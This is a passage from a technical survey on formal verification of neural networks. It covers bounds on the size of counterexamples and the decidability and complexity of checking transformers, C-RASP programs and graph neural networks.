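The resulting bound is far too large for exhaustive search. Sälzer and colleagues define an encoder's size t as the sum of its letters, layers, heads, dimensions, period and bits, and they allow up to 2^(t⁶) blocks. An encoder with two letters, one layer, one head, two dimensions, period 1 and 4-bit numbers has size 11, so the bound is 2^(1,771,561). But since the bound is exponential, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME.

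If the position encodings can be arbitrary, fixed precision still forces them to repeat or become constant eventually, but this may take 2ᵇ positions. The problem remains decidable, but the same proof gives only a doubly exponential bound.

### Satisfiability with a length limit

The small-word property connects satisfiability without a length limit to the length-limited version described earlier. For sufficiently expressive encoders, that version is NP-complete when the limit is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete when it is written in binary. The bound 2^(t⁶) has only about t⁶ binary digits, so we can use it as the limit, written in binary, without making the input exponentially longer.

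The tiling puzzles in the hardness proof fill a triangle with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. A word lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder checks it in four layers. The first two layers compute each tile's row and column from its position in the word. In the third, one head attends to the previous tile, one to the next tile, and one to the tile in the same column of the next row, which is r + 1 positions later for a tile in row r, counting rows from 0. The fourth layer collects any errors. A triangle with 1,000 rows has 500,500 tiles, but the limit on word length can be written in only 19 binary digits. With arbitrary position encodings, the encoder itself can reject longer words, so satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard even at fixed precision and without a separate limit.

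For state-space models with a length limit but no limit on precision, Alsmann and Lange also prove that the problem is NP-complete when the length limit is written in unary. When it is written in binary, they show that the problem is in NEXPTIME and, for the diagonal models above, PSPACE-hard. The exact complexity of the binary case is open.

### A counter whose shortest word has 96 symbols

Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers with unique hard attention, in which each head copies the vector at the single position with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule selects the leftmost or the rightmost. A mask can also restrict a head to positions before the current one. With this mask and the rightmost rule, a head can find the most recent occurrence of a symbol, which makes it possible to check a counter.

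Their example accepts only words such as

0000a#0001b#0010a# … 1110a#1111b#.

Each block consists of four bits, a letter (a, b or c) and the separator #. The bits must count from 0000 to 1111 across the blocks. Neighbouring letters must form an allowed pair, here ab, ba, bc or cb. Besides the block format, the transformer has to check the following.

- At every # after the first, a head selects the most recent earlier # and compares the two 4-bit numbers. To add 1 in binary, we change the 1s at the right-hand end to 0s and the next 0 to 1, and leave the other bits alone. For example, 0011 becomes 0100.
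- At every letter after the first, another head selects the most recent earlier letter and checks that the pair is allowed.
- The first number must be 0000 and the last must be 1111.

With 4 bits, every accepted word has 16 blocks of 6 symbols, or 96 symbols. With n bits, it has 2ⁿ blocks of n + 2 symbols, while the size of the transformer grows only polynomially in n. For n = 20, the shortest accepted word has about 23 million symbols.

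### Stacking rows

So far the bound is only exponential, as for recurrent networks. To get a doubly exponential one, Bergsträßer and colleagues let the counter restart at 0000 after 1111. The word then consists of rows of 16 blocks, and each block's four bits give its column. At each #, a head can select the most recent earlier # with the same four bits, which is one row back. The transformer can therefore compare every block with the one in the same column of the previous row.

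This lets the letters of a whole row act as a second, much larger counter. In a simplified version of the construction, each letter encodes one bit and whether a carry arrives from the block to its left. The first row is all zeros, each later row must be the previous row plus 1, and the last row must be all ones. A bit flips exactly when a carry arrives, and the carry continues only if the old bit was 1. A head that selects the previous block checks the carry, and one that selects the same column in the previous row checks the bit.

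With n = 4, each row holds a 16-bit number, so counting from all zeros to all ones takes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 rows.

| Column bits n | Symbols per row | Rows | Symbols in the shortest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 256 |
| 3 | 40 | 256 | 10,240 |
| 4 | 96 | 65,536 | 6,291,456 |
| 5 | 224 | about 4.3 billion | about 960 billion |
| 6 | 512 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | about 9.4 × 10²¹ |

In the original proof, each row represents one step of a Turing machine that counts in binary on a tape with 2ⁿ cells. Using a row for each step takes more rows, but the same method can encode any computation on a tape of that length. Bergsträßer and colleagues conclude that for some transformers of size polynomial in n, the shortest accepted word has length at least 2^(2ⁿ).

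A recurrent network that accepts the same words needs a state of more than 2ⁿ bits, because a network with kD bits of state has a shortest accepted word of fewer than 2^(kD) letters. For n = 20, that is more than a million bits. The transformer doesn't need such a large state because the previous row remains in the input, where its heads can look up each block when they need it.

### EXPSPACE-completeness, and masks that lower it

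Satisfiability for these transformers is EXPSPACE-complete. The hardness proof uses the stacking construction but replaces the counter with an arbitrary tiling puzzle that has 2ⁿ columns and any number of rows. Deciding whether such a puzzle has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete.

For the upper bound, Bergsträßer and colleagues translate a transformer into a formula of linear temporal logic that is at most exponentially longer. The weights can be any fractions, but each head copies one vector instead of averaging many, so every value in the computation needs only polynomially many bits. An algorithm can decide whether the formula is satisfiable using memory polynomial in the formula's length, and therefore at most exponential in the transformer's size. By the logic's small model property, the shortest accepted word has length at most doubly exponential in the transformer's size, which matches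 the lower bound.

The tie-breaking rule affects the complexity. The hardness proof needs only heads that attend to earlier positions and select the rightmost of the best matches. The problem is in NEXPTIME if every head attends to earlier positions and selects the leftmost best match, or if every head attends to later positions and selects the rightmost. In the leftmost case, a head always finds the first #, so it cannot compare each block with the one before it.

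The formula for such a transformer needs only one temporal operator, "at some earlier position". Yang and colleagues use the fact that satisfiable formulas of this kind have models of polynomial length. Since the formula is at most exponentially longer than the transformer, the length of the shortest accepted word is again at most exponential in the transformer's size.

### Why both transformer bounds are correct

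The exponential bound of Sälzer and colleagues and the doubly exponential example of Bergsträßer and colleagues apply to different kinds of transformers. The important differences are the masks and how attention heads handle ties. Precision does not explain the gap, because the doubly exponential example also works with fixed-precision integers.

The encoders of Sälzer and colleagues have no mask, and their heads average over tied positions. Apart from rounding and the role of the last letter, the output depends only on how often each letter occurs at each place in the period p, so swapping two blocks of p letters does not change it. To recognise a long counter, the encoder would need a period as long as the counter's run, and the period counts towards the encoder's size.

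With a mask, the vector at a position can depend on everything before that position, so the same letter can have a different vector in every block. The bound of s·p vectors per layer then no longer applies, and neither does the exponential bound that relies on it.

A mask alone, however, is not enough to make the shortest accepted word doubly exponentially long. Yang and colleagues also study softmax transformers that have a mask but no position encodings and round to a fixed number of bits even inside attention. They prove an exponential upper bound on the length of the shortest accepted word and show that this bound is the best possible in general. With p bits of precision, a single layer can recognise the words with at least 2ᵖ a's, and the shortest of these has 2ᵖ letters.

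*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives an explicit length such that if two transformers of this kind give the same outputs on all words up to that length, they do so on all words. The proof represents the comparison as an automaton that never returns to a state after leaving it, because later letters cannot remove information the transformers have already stored. The longest path through this automaton bounds the length of the shortest word on which the transformers differ.

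One version of their bound contains the factor v^(d+1), where v is the number of values in the number format and d is the number of dimensions per head. With 16-bit numbers and 64 dimensions, this factor is 2¹⁰⁴⁰, or about 10³¹³. A second version omits this factor and can be smaller when the alphabet is small. Both include a constant that depends on the number format, and Henry and colleagues say such constants are too large for the results to give realistic numbers. If some heads attend only to the last W positions, the first version grows by a factor of WL + 1 for L layers. Such heads can compare neighbouring blocks, but they would need a window of exponential length to reach the same column in the previous row.

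| Fixed-precision model | Shortest accepted word, worst case | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, D numbers of k bits | Less than 2^(kD) | In PSPACE for state-space models |
| Encoder without mask, periodic positions | At most exponential | In NEXPTIME |
| Softmax with mask, no position encodings | Exponential | In NEXPTIME |
| Hard attention, earlier positions, leftmost match | At most exponential | In NEXPTIME |
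| Hard attention, earlier positions, rightmost match | Doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete |

### The context window as a bound

The context window of a deployed language model is itself a length bound and needs no proof. Take a vocabulary of 10⁵ tokens and a window of 10⁶ tokens. The number of inputs that fill the window is

(10⁵)^(10⁶) = 10^(5,000,000),

which is a 1 followed by five million zeros. Shorter inputs add only about 0.001% to this.

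Each candidate counterexample is small, though. A token takes 17 bits, so a full window of a million tokens takes about 2 megabytes, and checking it takes one run of the model. As with ReLU networks, a counterexample is easy to store and check but may be very hard to find.

For a recurrent network, searching through states can take much less computation than searching through words. A state made up of 1,000 16-bit numbers can take about 10⁴⁸¹⁶ values, far fewer than 10^(5,000,000) but still far too many to list.

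A window of a million tokens is shorter than almost all the bounds above. Even the state-counting bound exceeds it once a recurrent network has 20 bits of state. But checking only inputs that fit in the window proves a weaker property than checking inputs of every length. The stacked counter with n = 4 accepts no word of fewer than 6,291,456 symbols, so with a window of a million it would reject every input. A proof of this would be correct, but it would no longer apply if the developer extended the window to ten million.

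Bergsträßer and colleagues note that practical verification tools still largely cannot handle transformers. Their hardness proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters, so they suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

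## Transformers that count: no computable bound on length

The bounds for fixed-precision transformers rely on rounding inside attention, which stops a head from counting past a fixed number. If a head can compare counts exactly in words of any length, two layers are enough to make verification undecidable. No algorithm can then compute a bound on the length of the shortest counterexample.

### A language of counting rules

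C-RASP (Counting RASP) is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) to describe what transformers can compute. A program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position of the input word. The expression #a is the number of a's from the start of the word up to and including the current position. Rules can add and subtract counts, multiply them by fixed whole numbers, compare the results, and combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The program accepts a word if its last rule is true at the last position.

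The majority language consists of the words with more a's than b's. Its program has one rule:

#a > #b.

On the word abbaa, #a takes the values 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and #b takes the values 0, 1, 2, 2, 2. The rule is true at the last position, so the program accepts.

Rules can also count the positions at which another rule is true. A program for balanced brackets needs this:

V: #] > #[
D: #V = 0 and #[ = #].

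V is true at each position where closing brackets outnumber opening brackets so far. D accepts if V was never true and the whole string has equal numbers of each. This program has depth 2 because it counts the positions where V is true, and V itself depends on counts. The majority program has depth 1.

A transformer can apply such rules by averaging. Suppose a head gives equal weight to every position so far, and each a has the value −1 and each b the value 1. At position n, the average is (#b − #a)/n, which is negative exactly when the a's outnumber the b's. In a word of 1,000,001 letters with one more a than b, the average is about −0.000001. If the network rounds down after averaging, the result is still negative, so the network can detect one extra a at any length.

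Yang and colleagues use the fact that C-RASP is exactly equivalent to a class of softmax transformers. These transformers have a mask and no position encodings, and they round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention. The depth of a C-RASP program corresponds to the number of layers in the transformer.

### Length complexity with one layer and with two

The length complexity for size c is the smallest number N such that any two programs of size at most c that accept different sets of words disagree on some word of at most N letters. Chen and colleagues introduced it to study learning, but it also bounds counterexamples. One of the two programs can be one that rejects every word, so if a program of size c accepts at least one word, it accepts one of at most N letters.

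Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for two restricted classes of programs over the letters 0 and 1. A program in the one-layer class accepts a word of length n with k ones if

a·k − b·n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Any two different programs of this kind disagree on some word whose length is at most of order T². For example, "more than 8/9 of the letters are ones" and "more than 9/10 of the letters are ones" first disagree at length 10, on words with nine ones.

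For T = 1,000, T² is a million. There are far too many words of that length to try them all, but the program depends only on k and n. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs of k and n up to length one million, and a computer checking a billion pairs per second would check them all in about eight minutes.

In the two-layer class, each of the first layer's K heads tests at every position whether the share of ones so far exceeds some fraction. The second layer counts how often each head's test was true, multiplies the counts by fixed weights, and compares the total with a multiple of n. If all constants are at most T, words of length T^O(K) are enough, where the exponent is at most a constant multiple of K. Chen and colleagues have no matching lower bound, but their best guess is that lengths of order T^K are necessary for K up to about log T. With T = 1,000 and K = 5, that would be 10¹⁵ letters.

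The proof represents each word as a path that moves one step right for every letter and one step up for every 1. Each head corresponds to a line through the origin, and its test is true while the path is above the line. The output depends only on the fraction of the path that lies above each line. Chen and colleagues show that the possible combinations of these fractions form finitely many polytopes, regions with flat sides. If two programs disagree, they disagree throughout some part of a polytope. Because all the constants are at most T, this part cannot be arbitrarily thin, so it contains a point whose coordinates have small denominators. A word of limited length can come close enough to that point for the programs to disagree on it.

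### Turning equations into words

Yang and colleagues proved that these bounds do not extend to C-RASP in general. No algorithm can decide whether a given program accepts at least one word, even for programs of depth 2. A computable bound on the length of the shortest accepted word would give such an algorithm, so no such bound exists.

The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients and whole-number unknowns. In his tenth problem, posed in 1900, David Hilbert asked for a method to decide whether such an equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can do this, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Yang and colleagues translate each equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some word exactly when the equation has a solution in natural numbers, including zero.

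The first step is to split the equation into small ones of the forms x = c, x + y = z and x·y = z. For example, x(x + 1) = 6 becomes

u = 1, x + u = y, x·y = z, z = 6.

Each unknown is a letter, and its value is the number of times the letter occurs. The word has one block for each small equation, with a separator $ between blocks. A block for z = 6 contains only six z's, which the program checks with #z = 6. A block for x + u = y may contain only the letters x, u and y, and the program checks that #x + #u = #y.

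Multiplication is harder, because C-RASP has no rule for the product of two counts. The word has to encode the product as repeated addition, and the program has to check it. If x = n and y = m, the word could be n x's followed by m groups, each with n z's and one y, so that z occurs n·m times. The program would then have to check that every group has n z's, which is difficult because # counts from the start of the word, not the group.

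Yang and colleagues solve this with a second copy of y and z, written here as Y and Z. The block becomes

xⁿ (zⁿ y Zⁿ Y)ᵐ,

where an exponent means repetition. For n = 2 and m = 3, this is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY,

with two x's, three y's and six z's. The copies Y and Z do not stand for unknowns. They let the program measure each group by comparing running totals, using the following conditions.

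1. At every position, #y equals #Y or #Y + 1, so y and Y take turns.
2. An x appears only before the first y and the first z. A z appears only while #y = #Y, and a Z only while #y = #Y + 1.
3. At every y, #z − #Z = #x.
4. At every Y, #z = #Z.
5. At the end of the block, #y = #Y and #z = #Z.

At the first y, there are no Z's yet, so condition 3 forces the first group to have n z's. By the first Y, condition 4 requires the number of Z's to equal the number of z's, so there are n Z's too. At the second y, there must again be n more z's than Z's, so the second group also has n z's. The same argument applies to every later group. Condition 5 prevents the block from stopping halfway through a group or adding extra z's after the last Y.

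All five conditions compare sums and differences of counts, which C-RASP can do. To check a condition at every position, the program counts the positions where the condition fails and checks that this count is zero.

The program must also keep the blocks apart. To count the x's in the third block, it counts the positions that hold an x and have exactly two separators before them. If an unknown appears in several equations, its counts in their blocks must agree. For x(x + 1) = 6, one accepted word is

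u $ xxuyyy $ xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY $ zzzzzz.

It has 36 letters, counting the separators, and gives the solution x = 2. The other accepted words differ from it only in the order of the letters in the second block. If the last equation is z = 7 instead, the program accepts no word, because no whole number satisfies x(x + 1) = 7.

Counting within blocks can nest counts more than two deep, but Yang and colleagues show how to reduce any program to depth 2 without changing whether it accepts at least one word. The new program reads letters with extra labels that record whether each inner rule is true at that position, and it checks that every label is correct. Each check needs only one count inside another, however deep the original program was.

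### How long the shortest word can be

The equation

x² − 61y² = 1

has the trivial solution x = 1, y = 0. If y must be positive, the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980. The block that computes x² contains x² z's and equally many Z's, or about 6.2 × 10¹⁸ letters. With the blocks for the other operations, the shortest accepted word has about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ letters. Reading it at a billion letters per second would take about 600 years.

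The length is also hard to guess from the program. Replacing 61 with 60 makes the smallest solution x = 31, y = 4, and a word of about 6,000 letters is enough. With 62, the smallest solution is x = 63, y = 8.

Equations of this form always have a positive solution when the coefficient of y² is not a perfect square, and known methods find it, so these equations don't themselves rule out a computable bound. Other equations have solutions that grow much faster. The theorem that resolved Hilbert's tenth problem implies that for every computable function f, there is a Diophantine equation in n, v and some further unknowns that has a solution exactly when v = f(n).

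For example, let f(n) be a tower of n twos, so f(3) = 2^(2²) = 16 and f(4) = 65,536. Adding an equation that fixes n at 1,000 forces every accepted word to contain at least f(1,000) v's. The program is only a few symbols longer than it is for n = 10, because it stores constants in binary. The same construction works for any computable f, so the length complexity of C-RASP eventually exceeds every computable function of program size.

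This is compatible with the two-layer bound of Chen and colleagues, because their programs compare only proportions and cannot use rules that contain a fixed number, such as #a − #b ≤ 4. Yang and colleagues show that these restricted programs cannot recognise balanced brackets with a fixed maximum nesting depth, while general programs of depth 2 can.

They also compare their theorem with an exponential bound by Izzo, Nichani and Lee for a kind of two-layer transformer with unlimited precision. In that model, the functions applied at each position are Lipschitz continuous, so a small change in their input causes only a small change in their output. But to test whether two counts are equal, a network has to turn a difference of 1/n into a definite yes or no, even for very large n. All known translations of C-RASP into transformers do this with a function that is not Lipschitz continuous, such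 as rounding, a step function or layer normalisation.

### Tilings and multiplication by averaging

The first proof of undecidability for transformer encoders, by Sälzer and colleagues, used tilings instead of equations. No algorithm can decide, for a given set of tiles, whether a triangle of any size has a legal tiling that starts and ends with specified tiles. Their four-layer encoder, described earlier for triangles of limited size, accepts exactly the words that list such a tiling row by row.

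This encoder needs hard attention that averages over ties, and position encodings that contain both the position i and the sum of all positions up to i. At position one million, the sum is about 5 × 10¹¹, which takes 39 bits. In general, the number of bits needed for each number in the computation is proportional to the logarithm of the word's length. The encoder therefore still works at logarithmic precision, and the problem stays undecidable. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the same is true of softmax attention.

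*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is, for a much simpler architecture with two attention layers, no mask and no position encodings. Every head attends equally to all positions, a special case of softmax where all the scores are the same. The proof also starts from Diophantine equations, but the network does the multiplication itself.

Take a word with two a's, three b's and an end marker, so six positions in total. The first layer computes the share of a's, 2/6 = 1/3, and stores it at every position. A ReLU network then keeps this number at the three positions with a b and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The second layer averages the results:

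(1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1/6 = (2 × 3)/6².

This is the product of the two counts, divided by the square of the number of positions. Two layers are enough because any Diophantine equation can be rewritten as a system of equations with products of at most two unknowns. The result does not hold for one layer.

These transformers ignore the order of the letters. C-RASP programs that ignore order can check only linear conditions on the letter counts, apart from remainders, so Yang and colleagues' proof has to use letter order to represent multiplication. They consider their theorem stronger than the earlier ones because C-RASP is the more restricted model.

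| Transformer | Precision | Position information | Layers | Problem encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, averaging ties | Exact or logarithmic | Positions and their sums | 4 | Tiling |
| Uniform or softmax attention | Exact or logarithmic | None | 2 | Diophantine equations |
| Softmax attention, equivalent to C-RASP | Fixed outside attention | Mask only | 2 | Diophantine equations |

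Verification stays decidable when every head selects a single position. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two such transformers accept the same words is EXPSPACE-complete, as is satisfiability for these transformers.

In all these undecidable cases, one can still check any single word by running the transformer on it. This may not work if the transformer can write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) shows that such transformers can simulate any computer program, using C-RASP's counting to represent a machine that stores its data in counters. If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether the transformer ever accepts a given input.

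### Fixed precision brings back an exponential bound

The main objection to these theorems is that real hardware computes with a fixed number of bits, inside attention as well as outside it. Suppose numbers are rounded down to ten bits after the binary point. A head that attends equally to 2,000 positions should give each a weight of 1/2,000, but the smallest positive number in this format is 1/1,024, so every weight becomes zero. With s bits after the point, at most 2ˢ positions can have a positive weight, so the head can no longer compare arbitrarily large counts.

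Yang and colleagues call what remains positive C-RASP. Its rules can compare sums of counts with a fixed number, as in #a + 2·#b ≥ 5, but they cannot subtract one count from another. This excludes the rule #a > #b and the conditions in the multiplication block. Positive C-RASP recognises the same languages as the softmax transformers from the previous section that also round inside attention.

To bound the length of the shortest accepted word, they first split each sum into separate conditions on its counts. For example, #a + #b ≥ 2 becomes

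#a ≥ 2, or #b ≥ 2, or both #a ≥ 1 and #b ≥ 1.

They then replace each condition with a formula of temporal logic. The condition #a ≥ 3 becomes "there is an a, with another a before it, and another before that". A threshold of a million takes 20 bits to write in the program but a million nested steps in the formula, so the formula can be exponentially longer than the program. Every satisfiable formula of this kind is satisfied by some word of length polynomial in the formula's size, a fact already used to prove the bounds for fixed-precision models. The shortest accepted word is therefore at most exponential in the size of the program.

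Any general bound must be at least exponential, as with the transformer layer that needs 2ᵖ a's. For example, the program #a = 1,000,000 accepts only words of at least a million letters, and each extra bit in the constant can double this minimum length.

The proof for transformers first translates the network into positive C-RASP. Attention can add negative values, which positive C-RASP cannot express directly, so the translation adds a large constant to each term with positive weight and corrects the total afterwards. This works because the number of such terms is limited. With p bits of precision and d dimensions, the bound on the size of the resulting program contains the factor 2^(p³d). For 16-bit numbers and 64 dimensions, this is 2^(262,144), or about 10^(78,913). The final bound on word length is only exponential in a polynomial of the transformer's size, but it is far too large for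 exhaustive testing.

The objection is therefore correct about decidability but makes little difference to what a verifier can search. It also depends on an idealised number format. Common floating-point formats with eight exponent bits can represent weights as small as about 10⁻³⁸, so equal weights do not round to zero at any length a computer can store. Sums of many terms do lose accuracy at much shorter lengths. At lengths people can test, a model that counts may describe a network better than one that cannot. Fixed-precision transformers of this kind cannot recognise majority at every length, but *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that trained transformers generalise well on it.

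### Verifying individual programs

Undecidability rules out an algorithm that works for every C-RASP program, but many individual programs are still easy to verify. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, translate C-RASP into Lustre, a language for embedded control software. Each count becomes a variable that the Lustre program updates as it reads each letter. A model checker called Kind 2 then tries to prove a property for words of every length. If it finds a violation, it returns a run that shows which word caused it.

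They used this to simplify programs. A search proposes a smaller program, and Kind 2 checks whether that program accepts the same words as the original. If not, the word on which they differ becomes a new test for the search. Within a limit of 300 seconds, the method found a program and proved it equivalent for 15 of 18 languages. Majority took nine rounds and about 20 seconds of verification, and balanced brackets took 21 rounds and about 42 seconds. For the other three languages, the search may not have found a correct program in time, so these failures do not necessarily mean that verification was too hard.

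These proofs concern programs, so applying them to a trained transformer requires a program that computes the same function. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers similar to GPT-2. They first translate the network into a related language, D-RASP. The translation is exact if each layer normalisation can be replaced by a linear function, but it produces an exponentially large program. They then remove parts of the program that have little effect on the output and replace others with simple standard operations.

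Extracting a program from a trained network often produces a short, readable one if the network works on longer inputs than it was trained on, but fails if it does not. One extracted program, for example, finds the majority by comparing letter frequencies. These successes suggest that some trained networks compute something far simpler than the programs in the undecidability proof, which have to encode arbitrary equations. But Huang and colleagues count an extracted program as faithful if its predictions match the network's on at least 90% of inputs, so a proof about the program does not rule out a counterexample among the inputs where the two differ.

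## Graph neural networks: how large a graph must be checked

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph whose nodes carry vectors of numbers, such as a molecule with a vector for each atom. In each layer, the GNN updates these vectors by message passing: every node adds up its neighbours' vectors and feeds the sum, along with its own vector, into a small feedforward network, which returns the node's new vector. All nodes share this network, so the GNN can process graphs with any number of nodes, and counterexamples can therefore be arbitrarily large.

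A node classifier computes its answer from the final vector of one chosen node. A graph classifier computes its answer from the sum of the final vectors of all nodes. This sum is a global readout, and adding one can turn a problem with a small bound on graph size into one with no computable bound.

### Unrolling the graph around one node

Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025), in *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, give the example of a node classifier that looks for bots in a social network. Each account has one feature x, the number of messages it sends per minute. After one layer, the classifier computes two scores:

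y₁ = ReLU(x/125) and y₂ = (sum of x over all friends)/1000.

The property requires y₁ ≥ 0.6 for every account with x ≥ 100. It holds because y₁ is at least 0.8 for these accounts. It fails if the required minimum is raised to 0.9. The paper's counterexample is a five-node graph consisting of an account with x = 100 and four friends with x = 250. Friends don't affect y₁, so the account on its own is a smaller counterexample.

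In general, a node's vector after L layers depends only on nodes within L steps of it. This region can contain cycles, but we can unroll it into a tree. The root is a copy of the node, its children are copies of the node's neighbours, their children are copies of the neighbours' neighbours, and so on for L levels below the root. For example, if the graph is a triangle with nodes a, b and c, and the GNN has two layers, the tree for a has seven nodes. The root a has children b and c, b has children a and c, and c has children a and b.

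Every copy starts with the same vector as its original. After one layer, all copies above the bottom level still match their originals, because their neighbours are copies of the originals' neighbours. Each further layer can break the match one level higher, but the root still matches after L layers. The classifier therefore gives the same answer for the tree as for the original graph.

If no node has more than k neighbours, the tree has at most

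1 + k + k² + … + k^L

nodes. For k = 4 and L = 3, that is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85. This count is for one-way edges, where a node reads only from the nodes its edges point to. With two-way edges, the parent already counts as one of a child's neighbours, so 53 nodes are enough. The bound grows quickly with the degree, which is the largest number of neighbours of any node. For k = 100 and three layers, it is 1,010,101 nodes.

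The nodes' vectors can still contain any real numbers, so Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, go through the possible tree shapes one at a time. For a fixed shape, the computation is an ordinary ReLU network whose inputs are the vectors of all the nodes, so any complete verifier for ReLU networks can check it. With two-way edges, degree 4 and three layers, there are 82,251 shapes, and each needs its own query.

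This method decides every property that limits the degree and otherwise consists of linear conditions on the output and on the vectors within a fixed distance of the chosen node. If that distance is greater than L, the tree needs more levels. These properties include robustness, for example to an attacker who may change some features and add or remove a few edges. Earlier work on robustness mostly considered limited changes to one given graph, whereas this result also covers properties of all graphs up to a given degree.

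### Why graph classifiers have no computable bound

Unrolling doesn't work with a global readout, because the tree can contain several copies of a node and each copy adds to the total. Sälzer and Lange prove that no other method works for all graph classifiers either. They start from Post's correspondence problem, in which each tile has one word on top and another below. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same word in both rows. For example, take these three tiles:

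| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb in both rows. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether such a sequence exists. The proof turns this question into one about a graph classifier.

1. Represent a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes spells the top word and another spells the bottom word, with an edge between letters in the same position. A third chain has one node for each tile used, connected to the letters where that tile starts in each row. In the example, the chains have nine, nine and four nodes.
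2. Describe these graphs by a graph linear program. This consists of conditions that every node must satisfy, built with "and" and "or" from linear inequalities about its own vector and the sum of its neighbours' vectors. It also includes linear inequalities about the sum of all vectors in the graph.
3. Translate the inequalities into ReLUs. For example, z ≤ m becomes ReLU(ReLU(z − m) − ReLU(z − m − 1)), which is 0 if the inequality holds and positive otherwise. For "and", the network adds the results. The translation of "or" is more complicated and requires at least one side to involve only whole numbers, which is always the case here.
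4. Add up the results for all nodes in the readout. None of them is negative, so the total is 0 exactly when every node satisfies its conditions. The readout then checks the inequalities about the whole graph in the same way.

The classifier outputs 0 for some graph exactly when the tiles have a solution.

The readout also rules out graphs that look correct around every node, which a classifier that sees only one neighbourhood could not do. For example, the nodes in a chain are numbered by position. The first node has 1, its neighbour has 2, and every middle node has the average of its two neighbours' numbers. But a separate ring of nodes that all carry the number 7 also passes these checks. To exclude it, the program counts all the nodes marked as part of the chain and requires the count to equal the number on the last node.

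The undecidability proof for graph classifiers needs only one message-passing layer and graphs in which every node has at most four neighbours. For a node classifier with the same limits, checking a tree of five nodes would be enough. For graph classifiers, no computable bound on the number of nodes exists. If one did, verifying a ReLU network for each graph shape up to that size would decide Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

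Sälzer and Lange note that node classifiers have the same problem if the property guarantees a node connected to all others, because that node can check the whole graph, as the readout does.

The readout alone does not make verification undecidable, because the proof also needs vectors that can store a node's position in an arbitrarily long chain. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) shows that verification is decidable for GNNs with readout if the weights are integers, the input features are 0 or 1, and the activation function clips every value to between 0 and 1. The sums can still be arbitrarily large, but clipping prevents large values from reaching the next layer.

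### Fixed precision without a readout

Sälzer and colleagues prove that verifying quantised GNNs without a readout is PSPACE-complete, with or without a limit on the degree. Verifying quantised feedforward networks against linear properties is only NP-complete. GNNs are harder to verify because the unrolled tree can be exponentially larger than the network.

The algorithm saves memory by storing only one branch of the tree at a time, plus running totals. It guesses the values at the root, including the sums that the root should receive from its children. It then guesses the values at one child, checks everything below that child, adds the child's values to a running total, and frees the memory before moving on to the next child. For the tree of 85 nodes, each stored branch has four nodes.

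If the number of layers is fixed and the degree limit is written in unary, the tree has polynomial size and is a short witness, so deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP.

Even if the degree is unbounded, fixed precision limits how many neighbours per node must be checked. If a node has 2ⁿ or more neighbours, an n-bit running total over them must repeat a value, and we can cut the neighbours between the repeats without changing the final sum, as with repeated states in a run. With 8-bit numbers, 255 neighbours are therefore enough for one sum. If m sums must be preserved at once, the same argument gives a limit of 2^(nm) − 1 neighbours. Sälzer and colleagues use a smaller limit, 2ⁿ times the length of the formula that describes the network and the property, but justify it only briefly. The PSPACE result holds with either limit, since the algorithm can write down both numbers in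 polynomial space.

For some networks, even the smallest counterexample is exponentially large. The hardness proof uses Boolean formulas with "for all" and "there exists" to build networks that accept only graphs containing a full binary tree. Each level of the tree sets one variable, with one child for true and one for false. Each leaf stands for a different assignment, so no two leaves can be the same node, and with 40 variables the tree has 2⁴⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 trillion. The proof needs only 3-bit numbers and graphs of degree 2.

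### Fixed precision with a readout

Adding a readout makes a GNN much harder to verify, though it has little effect on the computation needed to run it. Chernobrovkin and colleagues consider properties such as "every power plant that serves more than a thousand users is classified as essential". They prove that, for quantised GNNs with readout, deciding whether such a property holds is coNEXPTIME-complete. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is therefore NEXPTIME-complete.

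The algorithm groups nodes into types. A node's type lists the values that all expressions in the network and the property take at that node. With s expressions and n-bit numbers, there are at most 2^(ns) types. For 100 expressions and 8 bits, this bound is 2^800, or about 7 × 10^240.

Nodes of the same type need the same sums from their neighbours, so with one-way edges they can all point to the same neighbours. The algorithm then only has to find how many nodes of each type there should be, and how many neighbours with each value a node of that type should have. For example, if three neighbours have the value 5 and two have the value 1, their sum is 3·5 + 2·1 = 17. The conditions on these set sizes form an exponentially long formula. Deciding whether it is satisfiable is in NP, measured in the length of the formula, so the original problem is in NEXPTIME.

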